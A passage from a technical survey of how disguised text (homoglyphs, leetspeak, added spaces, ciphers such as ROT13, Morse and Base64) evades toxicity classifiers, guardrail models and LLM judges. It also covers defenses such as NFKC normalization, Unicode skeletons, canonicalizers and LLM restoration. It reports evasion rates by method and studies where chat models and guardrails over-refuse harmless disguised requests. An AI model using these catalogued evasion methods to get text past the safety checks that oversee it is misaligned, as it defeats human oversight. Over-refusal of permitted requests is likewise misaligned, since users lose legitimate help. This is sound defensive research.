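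Kudo's method varies the tokens instead of the spelling. Each time the model trains on a sentence, the tokenizer randomly picks one of several ways to split it, so the model learns that "ban" and "ana" together can mean the same as "banana". The method requires no change to the model's design, and it improved machine translation, especially with little training data and on unfamiliar kinds of text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest investigating it as a way to make models more robust, though neither paper tested it on content filters.

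Making the model larger helps only a little. In TokSuite, models with the same tokenizer lost 26 percent on average at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22 percent at 7 billion.

**Normalization before tokenizing.** XGLM's tokenizer first converts text to NFKC, a standard Unicode form that replaces many decorative letters with plain ones. It lost 11 percent on styled letters, while the other 13 tokenizers lost between 51 and 61 percent. This was the largest gain from any single feature in the study, and the conversion takes little computing.

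The published drawback is that such a model can't represent or produce the original styling. That matters for a chatbot that has to write styled text, but a classifier doesn't write text. NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic look-alikes or leetspeak, or correct misspellings. Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer also applies NFKC, but it deletes spaces too, which created the weakness Chester found.

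## Look-alike characters and leetspeak in hate-speech detection

Homoglyphs and leetspeak, which NFKC leaves unchanged, are common in abusive comments. Developers have tried to catch them by building classifiers that depend less on exact spelling and restoring ordinary spelling before classification. The history of Google's Perspective API shows how much changing the classifier can help.

### Google's Perspective API

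Perspective estimates how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released it with Google's anti-abuse team in early 2017. They define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They trained the model on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. A website sends Perspective a comment, receives a score, and decides what score is too high. The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag comments for its moderators.

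In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine example sentences from Perspective's website. They slightly misspelled the insulting words or put punctuation or spaces between the letters. The toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 percent to between 2 and 20 percent. A website that blocked comments scoring 50 percent or more would have stopped all nine originals and none of the altered versions. Nine hand-altered sentences are too few to show how often this would work in general, but a change that worked on a word in one sentence tended to work in others, so senders could reuse it.

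Although Perspective was a trained classifier, it behaved much like a word list on the test sentences. Most misspelled and random words received the same score, 34 percent, as one would expect if the model treated all unknown words alike. Scores also changed little when the researchers added "not" to deny that somebody was stupid, staying between 65 and 84 percent.

Hosseini and colleagues considered two defenses besides training on altered words. Temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the check would limit their attempts. Running a spelling checker before the classifier would undo many of the changes, though they warned that it might cause more false alarms.

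### A classifier that reads bytes

Five years later, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, described a model with no fixed vocabulary. It uses the Charformer design, which starts from single bytes and learns during training how to group them. At each position, it scores blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and mixes them in proportion to their scores. It then averages neighboring positions, which halves the length of the text and so reduces the computation needed to process bytes.

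Splitting "b4nana" into two-byte blocks gives "b4", "na" and "na", and only the first differs from the blocks of "banana". A model with a fixed vocabulary might instead fail to recognize the word at all.

To test this, Lees and colleagues disguised a set of English news comments. They listed readable substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and replaced each letter with a fixed probability between 0 and 50 percent. They also sometimes dropped vowels. At a replacement rate of 30 percent, a six-letter word has only a 12 percent chance of staying intact (0.7⁶).

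They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. All the models did about equally well on plain comments and worse as the disguise increased. The byte-level model beat the others at every level of disguise, including the older Perspective model and two models with fixed vocabularies.

Training on disguised comments narrowed the byte-level model's lead over mT5-small, a model with a fixed vocabulary, to 1.5 points. After training on comments with 30 percent of letters replaced, the byte-level model reached 86.0 percent, about its score on plain text, while mT5-small reached 84.5 percent, 2.1 points below its plain-text score. But the training used the same substitutes as the test, and people who write abusive comments can choose others.

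English-language websites did not get this improvement when Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021. Jigsaw used it for ten new languages and kept its existing models for English and the other languages it already supported. Lees and colleagues planned to move those languages to the new model later. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found serious weaknesses after the redesign, using a test that focused on meaning rather than spelling.

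According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help its users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

### NFKC and the skeleton

A filter can also convert look-alike characters before classifying the text, with any classifier. Unicode provides two tools that could help, and each merges a different set of characters.

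NFKC converts variants of a character to its ordinary form. These include full-width letters, which match the width of Chinese characters, and the bold and script letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. NFKC doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because they are letters of different alphabets.

The other tool merges characters that look alike. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), defines a procedure that converts a text into a "skeleton". Two texts count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

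1. Separate accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete characters that normally draw nothing on the screen.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative that Unicode's look-alike table gives for it, if there is one.
4. Separate any accented letters that the replacements have introduced.

The table shows what each tool does to "banana".

| Version | After NFKC | Skeleton |
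|---|---|---|
| Plain: banana | banana | banana |
| Bold mathematical letters: 𝐛𝐚𝐧𝐚𝐧𝐚 | banana | banana |
| One Cyrillic letter: bаnana | unchanged | banana |
| A tag character after the third letter | unchanged | banana |
| Leetspeak: b4n4n4 | unchanged | b4n4n4 |

In the Cyrillic version, the third step replaces code point 1072 with 97, which restores the Latin word. The second step removes the tag character. NFKC alone does not, so a program that normalizes text needs a separate rule for invisible characters. Neither tool converts the leetspeak version, because the look-alike table has no entry that turns "4" into "a".

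A filter that compares skeletons has to convert its word list as well as the message. The look-alike table replaces "m" with "rn" because they look similar in many fonts, which makes the skeleton of "lemon" "lernon". A search for "lemon" in the converted message would find nothing. The same replacement turns "com" into "corn", so a filter that listed "corn" would match every web address ending in ".com". The developer paultendo writes in *confusable detection without nfkc* that one project removed this replacement to reduce false positives.

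The same developer's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* lists characters that the two tools convert to different Latin letters or digits. One is "ſ", the long s of old printed books. NFKC converts it to "s", the letter it represents, while the look-alike table converts it to "f", which it resembles. A filter that used only the table would turn "Congreſs" into "Congrefs". Running NFKC first avoids all 31 conflicts, because it changes those characters before the filter applies the table.

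The table is incomplete too. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* compares 23,317 characters in 230 fonts and reports 793 look-alikes missing from the table, nearly half of them vertical strokes from little-used scripts. The Consortium does revise the data, and in May *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026) announced "significant revisions" to it for Unicode 18.0, which came out on September 16. An operator who stores the skeletons of a word list has to recompute them after each update, because a message and a list entry converted with different versions may no longer match.

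### Text honestly written in Cyrillic or Greek

The skeleton was meant for short names, such as usernames and web addresses, where one might imitate another. Comments are longer and can be in any language, and most Cyrillic letters in them are not disguises.

The Russian word "сор", for example, means "litter" and is pronounced "sor". All three of its letters look Latin, so its skeleton is "cop", and a filter that lists "cop" would flag it. The Greek word for "if", "αν", becomes "av". The Unicode Consortium warns that a search for such look-alikes is likely to flag many legitimate words in both Latin and Cyrillic.

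If a classifier receives the skeleton instead of the original text, a step meant to help with English could also make the filter much less accurate in another language. The Russian word for "ear", "ухо", becomes the Latin letters "yxo", which a classifier trained on Russian would no longer recognize.

A better test is whether a single word mixes alphabets. Unicode assigns each character to one or more scripts, and the standard describes how to check whether all the characters in a string share at least one. In the disguised "bаnana", the "b" is Latin and the first "а" is Cyrillic, so they share no script. Every letter of "сор" is Cyrillic, so the filter can leave that word unchanged.

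This check also makes mistakes. It flags legitimate terms such as "β-carotene", which combines Greek and Latin letters. It also misses English words imitated entirely with Cyrillic letters, such as the standard's example, "scope", because they don't mix scripts. To catch these, a filter would have to use the neighboring English words as context, which is easy in a long comment but impossible if the comment is a single word.

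Deleting invisible characters can also change legitimate text. In Persian, an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner controls whether neighboring letters connect. In the standard's example, the same letters mean "names" without it and "a letter" with it. Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, needs a similar character to write the country's name correctly. Unlike tag characters, these two need deletion rules that depend on the script. Otherwise the classifier may receive the wrong word, even if the filter cleans only a copy of the message.

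### Restoring words with a language model

People who write abuse keep finding new look-alike characters. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) found that new homoglyphs appeared every year from 2009 to 2022 in a collection of offensive tweets. They therefore tested whether a language model could restore the original words without a table of look-alikes.

To get disguised tweets whose original spelling they knew, they collected every word that contained a homoglyph from 1,000 of the offensive tweets and wrote out its normal form by hand. This gave 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. They put these spellings into a separate public set of hateful and harmless tweets, which produced 29,846 altered tweets. They used 1,100 to develop their instructions and the other 28,746 for the test.

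The researchers tried two methods with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the direct method, the model received the disguised tweet and replaced the non-Latin characters itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model filled the gaps. The program would turn "Bаnana", whose first "a" is non-Latin, into "B_nana", which is easy to complete. In both methods, the researchers gave the model up to ten solved examples.

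The table compares the results with two existing tools. NFKD is a form of Unicode normalization that makes the same kinds of replacement as NFKC but leaves accents separate from their letters. Unidecode is a program that converts text in any script to plain Latin characters. Similarity is 1 when the restored tweet matches the correct one. "Edits" is the average number of characters someone would still have to insert, delete or replace to correct a restored tweet. The last two columns come from 700 real tweets that people restored by hand.

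| Method | Similarity, altered tweets | Edits, altered tweets | Similarity, real tweets | Edits, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0.64 | 6.20 | 0.53 | 10.69 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 6.59 | 0.53 | 10.80 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 4.04 | 0.69 | 6.95 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.81 | 4.33 | 0.57 | 12.96 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 2.73 | 0.65 | 10.59 |
| GPT-4o mini, indirect | 0.91 | 2.10 | 0.75 | 7.08 |
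| GPT-4o mini, direct | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 3.44 |

GPT-4o mini did best with the direct method on both sets. The indirect method discards the shape of each character, which is often the best clue to the letter it replaces. It also leaves nothing to work with when a word consists entirely of homoglyphs, as 172 of the 2,433 spellings did.

Every method did worse on real tweets. Unidecode, a simple program, had higher similarity scores there than Llama with either method, so using a language model did not guarantee better results.

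The comparison also left out the most obvious competitor, the Unicode skeleton, which replaces characters using a table of look-alikes. None of the tools tested uses such a table. Unidecode converts letters mainly by sound, so it turns the Cyrillic "р", pronounced like "r", into "r" rather than the "p" it resembles. Cooper and colleagues also tested a program that converts Cyrillic by sound, and another form of Unicode normalization. Most of the homoglyphs in the data were Cyrillic, which Unicode's table covers well, so the skeleton might have done much better. The study shows that a good language model can restore the letters that homoglyphs replaced, but not that it does so better than a table made for the purpose.

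Restoration nearly eliminated the effect of the disguise on hate-speech detection. The researchers gave the 700 real tweets to four existing classifiers. The table shows their F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | Disguised | Restored by Unidecode | Restored by GPT-4o mini, direct | Restored by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
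| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Classifier 4 had a false negative rate of 84 percent on the disguised tweets. The rate fell to 25 percent after GPT-4o mini restored them, close to the 22 percent after restoration by hand. Unidecode halved the first classifier's F1 score, so a poor cleaning step can hurt detection more than the disguise does.

Training on disguised tweets also helped. When the researchers trained each classifier on four fifths of the tweets and tested it on the rest, three of the four scored 0.87 or 0.88 without restoration. With GPT-4o mini's direct restoration, all four scored 0.92 or 0.93. An operator with a few hundred labeled examples can therefore get much of the benefit without a language model, as long as new messages resemble the old ones.

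Language models also failed in ways that a table does not. Both models sometimes replaced letters in the swear words they were restoring with asterisks, which hides the words from a word list again. Llama often refused the task, typically when the solved examples contained offensive language. The researchers tried 80 sets of examples. With 20 of them, Llama refused more than a tenth of the tweets, and with the worst set it refused 95 percent. An operator would have to decide what to do with a message when the model refuses to restore it.

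Running a language model on every comment also takes far more computing than looking up characters in a table. A service with enough computing to do that could ask the model directly whether each comment is allowed. Restoration makes more sense for an operator who wants to keep an existing classifier, or who uses the model only for messages that contain a suspicious mix of scripts.

### The Polish classifier Baszta

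Baszta is a guardrail model with 124 million parameters that checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. In *Baszta*, its developers, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), report that it recognized only 41 percent of hateful test sentences that had spaces added inside words.

They added a canonicalizer that runs before the classifier. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and converts leetspeak. It leaves web links, email addresses and numbers unchanged. The classifier does not need retraining.

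For the test, the developers disguised 520 Polish prompts in six ways. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which was 0.496 on the undisguised prompts. They also counted how many of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions changed because of the disguise. With five categories, there are 2,600 decisions for each version. The share of the loss recovered is:

recovered = (F1 with canonicalizer − F1 without) ÷ (0.496 − F1 without)

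| Disguise | F1 without | F1 with | Loss recovered | Decisions changed without | Decisions changed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 100% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 69% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 87% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 90% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
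| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 54% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

With leetspeak, the number of changed decisions fell from about 185 to about 62. The canonicalizer undid the homoglyphs completely, but it recovered only about half of the loss when several disguises appeared together.

The developers chose not to restore missing accents. Polish "sad" means "orchard" and "sąd" means "court", so restoring them would require guessing which word the writer meant. Missing accents also hardly reduced the classifier's performance, probably because many Poles omit them in casual messages and the training data included such text.

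Górski and colleagues point out that their test was "a partly closed loop". They generated the disguises themselves and then reversed them, and they had trained the classifier on three of the six types of disguise. The results therefore show that the canonicalizer works on disguises its developers know about, but not how well it would work against an adaptive attacker.

The F1 scores are also imprecise, because the five categories count equally toward the average even though about 97 percent of the prompts concern crime and only four contain vulgarity. With no false alarms, missing one of those four prompts instead of finding them all would lower that category's F1 from 1 to 0.86 and the average by nearly 0.03, half of the improvement reported for leetspeak. The changed decisions are a steadier measure because each of the 2,600 decisions has the same weight, though a changed decision can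 also be a corrected mistake.

A more serious gap is that all 520 prompts belonged to forbidden categories, so the test could not show how often the canonicalizer makes the classifier flag harmless messages. In a separate test, with thresholds suited to real use, Baszta wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of safe texts, but the developers do not compare this rate with and without the canonicalizer.

### When a digit is a digit

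The main risk of reversing leetspeak is false alarms, because leetspeak uses digits, which also appear in prices, dates, addresses and product names. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word, by contrast, rarely has a legitimate purpose.

The same digit can also stand for different letters. If 1 can be "i", "l" or itself, and 0 can be "o" or itself, then "m1ll10n" has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible readings. Only one of them, "million", is an English word, so a dictionary lookup can find it. But "fa1l" can be "fail" or "fall", and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Unicode's look-alike table always replaces 1 with "l", so it would never produce "fail".

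A rule can limit the damage by changing digits only in words that also contain letters. This leaves "4 bananas" alone, but "mp3" becomes "mpe", and the part number B0075 becomes "boots". Most such results are nonsense that no word list contains, but they can still confuse a trained classifier. Checking the results against a dictionary would catch "mpe" but not "boots", because "boots" is a real word.

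Repeated letters are ambiguous in the same way. Reducing every run of a repeated letter to one turns "bannana" into "banana", but also turns the Polish "panna" ("maiden") into "pana" (a form of "sir"). A rule that acts only on three or more identical letters in a row leaves ordinary double letters unchanged, but it misses misspellings that double a letter, including some of those that lowered Perspective's scores in 2017.

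A filter can check both the original message and the converted copy, and flag the message if either version fails. A bad conversion then can't hide something the filter would have caught in the original. Using both checks also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the two together wrongly flag between 1 and 2 percent, depending on how often they make the same mistake. The classifier also has to run twice, though a service could save time by running the second check only when the conversion has changed something.

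Links, email addresses and numbers should be exempt from character replacement because they often contain arbitrary mixtures of letters and digits. The random code at the end of a shortened link may turn into a listed word, and a rule that replaces "$" with "s", "1" with "l" and "0" with "o" would turn "$100" into "sloo".

The protection also leaves disguised words inside links and email addresses disguised. Górski and colleagues did not test how much gets through this way. For links, an operator can partly compensate by checking the site's reputation, as Microsoft's mail filters do.

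## Ciphers and encodings: tests of guardrail models and LLM judges

Leetspeak and homoglyphs change some characters of a word and leave the rest as clues. A cipher or an encoding usually changes every character, so a filter can't judge the message without decoding it. Base64 is one example, and the table shows three others.

| Method | How it works | "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet | onanan |
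| Morse code | writes letters as dots and dashes | -... .- -. .- -. .- |
| Unicode numbers | writes each character's code point | 98 97 110 97 110 97 |

Anyone who knows the method can decode these ciphers and encodings, and all of them appear in the training data of large language models. Guardrail models are usually much smaller, and several tests since 2025 show that most can't decode such text.

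### The Joint Research Centre's test of 15 models

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrail models and a small chat model, Mistral 7B, which they prompted in two ways to act as a judge. Both work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They used 100 unsafe prompts from a public test set about severe risks and 100 safe prompts as a control, and altered them in four ways:

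- **Typos.** A program picked out the keywords and put one typing error in each, such as a missing letter or a neighboring key. There were five kinds.
- **Keyword disguises.** There were six, including leetspeak, removing the vowels, and putting spaces between the letters.
- **Ciphers.** These were ROT13, Morse code and Unicode numbers.
- **Veiled wording.** Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand with euphemisms, metaphors and ambiguous language, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning.

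The table shows how many unsafe prompts five of the models missed. For typos, keyword disguises and ciphers, a prompt counts as missed if any version of it got through, since a sender may be able to try them all.

| Model | Plain | Typos | Keyword disguises | Ciphers | Veiled wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 5% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
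| Mistral 7B with the better prompt | 2% | 36% | 57% | 100% | 36% |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3% | 47% | 64% | 100% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because it accounted for more than half of all guardrail downloads from Hugging Face by February 2025. No single kind of typo got more than 13 percent of the prompts past it, but different typos worked on different prompts, so together they reached 20 percent. A sender therefore gains a good deal from being able to try again. (The paper's text gives Llama Guard's rate for keyword disguises as 30 percent, but the table has 32.)

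With at least one of the three ciphers, 12 of the 15 models missed every unsafe prompt. The other three models missed 43, 50 and 89 percent of the unsafe prompts.

IBM's four models missed 3 to 9 percent of the prompts with veiled wording, and the other models each missed 21 to 51 percent. Veiled wording uses ordinary spelling, so a canonicalizer has nothing to undo.

An attack that gets past the guardrail succeeds only if the chatbot also understands the message and agrees to answer it. Bassani and Sanchez did not test whether chatbots would do so.

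### Blocking the disguise instead of the message

On the unsafe prompts, IBM's Granite Guardian models look almost immune to everything except ciphers. Their results on the safe prompts explain why. The next table compares the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that some of the models blocked when the keywords were in leetspeak. The last two columns give the difference between the two rates, which is zero for a filter that blocks everything or nothing.

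| Model | Unsafe leetspeak blocked | Safe leetspeak blocked | Difference | Difference in plain spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% | 99% | 1 point | 96 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 points | 98 points |
| Mistral 7B with the better prompt | 94% | 58% | 36 points | 98 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 3% | 56 points | 72 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 21% | 69 points | 99 points |

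All four Granite models blocked 92 to 99 percent of the safe leetspeak prompts. They missed the fewest harmful leetspeak prompts of the 15 models, but ranked last on the difference between the percentages of harmful and safe prompts blocked. A regular expression that blocked every prompt with a digit inside a word might do about as well on this test with a tiny fraction of the compute.

An operator might accept a filter that blocks safe prompts in leetspeak, since few people have a good reason to write to a chatbot that way. Blocking safe prompts over typos is harder to accept because typos are common. Granite Guardian 3 2B blocked between 40 and 62 percent of safe prompts that had a typo in each keyword, and IBM's other three models blocked 7 to 27 percent. The remaining 11 models blocked at most 3 percent.

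The cipher results make the same point more sharply:

| Model | ROT13: unsafe / safe blocked | Morse: unsafe / safe blocked | Unicode numbers: unsafe / safe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 57% / 29% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 96% / 95% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 48% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

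Granite Guardian 3 8B blocked nearly all prompts written in ROT13, all those in Unicode numbers and none in Morse code. Its verdicts depended on the cipher and hardly at all on the message. Such a model gives no protection against a disguise it has not learned to treat as suspicious. Llama Guard 3 8B apparently recovered some meaning from ROT13, because it blocked far more unsafe prompts than safe ones. With Unicode numbers, it blocked more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

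The characters-per-token filter of Zychlinski and Kainan likewise detects a disguise without finding out what the text says.

Developers can train a guardrail on disguised text, including harmless examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a model trained this way and tested on Russian wrongly flagged 13.9 percent of altered harmless requests, compared with 1.6 percent of unaltered ones. During development, changes that reduced false flags on disguised text repeatedly made the model miss more harmful requests, and vice versa.

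The training was also sensitive to small details. One test disguise imitates Russian typed with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet. An early build missed 67.5 percent of harmful requests in this form, because its training data used a version that replaced a few letters differently. After the developers matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5 percent. The builds differed in other ways too, so matching the letters may not explain the whole improvement.

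### Disguised harmless requests as a control

Chatbots that refuse requests on their own can mislead a tester in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain spelling and with homoglyphs. The table shows how many each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
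|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless and harmful homoglyph text equally often, so it had stopped distinguishing between them. A test with only harmful requests would not show this. All four models would score between 91 and 99 percent, with Llama first. Disguising the text made Mistral appear much safer, but it also raised Mistral's refusals of harmless requests from almost none to most.

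The disguised requests came inside a message that announced the encoding. To separate the effect of the announcement from that of the characters, the researchers also put undisguised text inside the same message. Llama then refused 83 percent of the harmless requests, so most of its extra refusals came from the announcement. Qwen refused 12 percent, about as many as without the announcement, so the homoglyphs themselves caused its extra refusals.

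This control takes little work, since a tester only has to run harmless prompts through an existing program. Evaluations often omit it because tests of disguises usually use harmful text, while tests of excessive refusal use ordinary spelling.

### The decoding gap

A disguise is dangerous when the chatbot can decode it and the guardrail can't. If neither can, the message gets through but conveys nothing. If both can, the guardrail can judge the message much as it would judge plain text.

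The guardrail and the chatbot often differ because operators want a guardrail that is fast and cheap to run. Most of the guardrail models in the Joint Research Centre's test have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the chatbot behind them may have many times more. A chatbot can also write out the decoded text and then work from it, while a guardrail that returns its verdict immediately cannot.

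*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in 19 ways and named the encoding in each message. The table shows how many requests each guardrail blocked.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible zero-width characters | 83 | 71 |
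| Combining marks, such as accents | 79 | 25 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Tag characters | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven other ciphers and encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

A guardrail only gives verdicts, so it can't be asked to write out a decoded message. The researchers instead gave the decoding task to the general-purpose models from which the two guardrails were built. Llama 3.1 8B recovered no messages with 12 of the 19 disguises, and Mistral 7B recovered none with 14. If the guardrails inherited these limits, that would explain most of the zeros in the table.

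Some of the zeros are easy to fix. NFKC would convert the full-width letters to plain text before WildGuard receives them. Tag characters are harder. In the loan emails, deleting the one tag restored the word, but here the entire request consists of tags, so deleting them leaves nothing to check. The operator then has to give the chatbot the cleaned text too, because the original still contains the full request.

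A canonicalizer can decode enciphered text before the guardrail checks it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes one that decodes Base64 with a standard library. For Caesar ciphers, it tries all 25 shifts and keeps the result that a language detector rates most like English.

More training is another possible remedy, but only if the guardrail already extracts a disguised prompt's meaning and then gives the wrong verdict. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless plain text using a guardrail's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They then applied the same probe to disguised prompts. If the probe can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations contain information about the harm.

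With zero-width characters, the probe found such information in about 8 in 100 of the harmful requests that Llama Guard let through, and about 7 in 100 of those that WildGuard let through. Better training might fix those errors. The researchers could not measure this for the ciphers, and they warn against concluding that the guardrails decoded nothing.

Their first results were far more dramatic but probably misleading. Under one Caesar cipher, the probe seemed to detect harm in 77 percent of the requests, while Llama Guard blocked none. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably picking up surface features. The harmful prompts were also longer on average (86 characters against 74), a difference that survives every encoding, and length alone had made several other ciphers look readable.

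There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* starts from a proof that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. A fast filter could still handle the common encodings, but some disguises will always get past it.

Checking the chatbot's answers, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do, helps because an answer in plain English needs no decoding. But an attacker can ask for an encoded answer, as attackers in the SaTML contest did.

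### Larger models as judges

An operator can also narrow the gap by using a larger model as the judge. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems in October 2026. Five were LLM judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and two were Meta's classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that generates no text and only returns probabilities for answers to preset questions.

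Meta's classifiers can't answer such questions, so they took part only in other tests. The remaining six systems received the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the same rules for deciding whether to pass, block or send them to review. Before any disguise, they performed as follows:

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Verdict changed on identical input | Median time |
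|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% | 23.9 s |

The researchers then altered the harmful requests and measured how often each system passed a request it had originally flagged. Translation into Chinese got 8 to 14 percent of these requests past the six systems, and the results were too close to rank them. Jev passed 9 percent with leetspeak and 10 percent with Base64, and it was the only system to pass none with homoglyphs.

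These evasion rates are far below those of the small guardrails. Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard blocked none of 100 Base64 requests from the same public test set. Jev still flagged about 71 of the 79 requests it had flagged in plain form.

That doesn't prove Jev decoded the Base64 messages. They included an instruction to decode and follow the text, and one of Jev's questions is whether a message tries to get around the assistant's rules, so the instruction alone may have made Jev more likely to flag them. Li and colleagues report no results for harmless requests in Base64, leetspeak or homoglyphs, so nobody can tell whether Jev resembles Llama Guard, which often recognizes a homoglyph message, or Granite Guardian, which blocks disguised text regardless of its content.

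Even without an attack, the LLM judges changed 4 to 8.6 percent of their verdicts when the researchers sent identical input again. A pass rate of 8 percent is therefore weak evidence that translation works against a judge, particularly one as variable as GLM-5.1. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the repeat test counts changes in either direction and includes harmless requests. Jev changed only 1 percent of its verdicts on these requests, so chance explains little of its results.

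False alarms are the larger problem. The systems flagged 9 to 27 percent of harmless requests in plain spelling. For most of the systems, that is about as large as the effect of translation, or larger. The harmless requests were designed to resemble the harmful ones in topic, so the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic. The LLM judges are also slow, and few users will wait 4 to 24 seconds for a check before every answer.

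Reframing the requests in plain language changed some verdicts far more than any encoding did. It got 56 percent of the flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9 percent past Jev, although Li and colleagues point out that passing the reframed requests was not necessarily a mistake.

In the first run of the translation test, the model that translated the requests silently refused 43 percent of them. As a result, Jev appeared to let through far fewer requests (8 percent) than the LLM judges did (23 to 38 percent). The difference disappeared once the researchers had a translation of every request. Testers who automate the disguise need to check that the disguised text still contains the request.

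The researchers also gave the six systems the undisguised text of 100 phishing emails. The systems caught 61 to 81 percent, with almost no false alarms. So even a large model misses many phishing emails when it has only the text, which helps explain why Microsoft's checks on senders and links mattered so much against the loan campaign.

### Public prompts and new ones

A guardrail can do well on a test because its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails for this, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts gave a plausible business or research reason for the request, in plain English, and none contained ciphers.

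Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, and Young concludes that it generalizes best.

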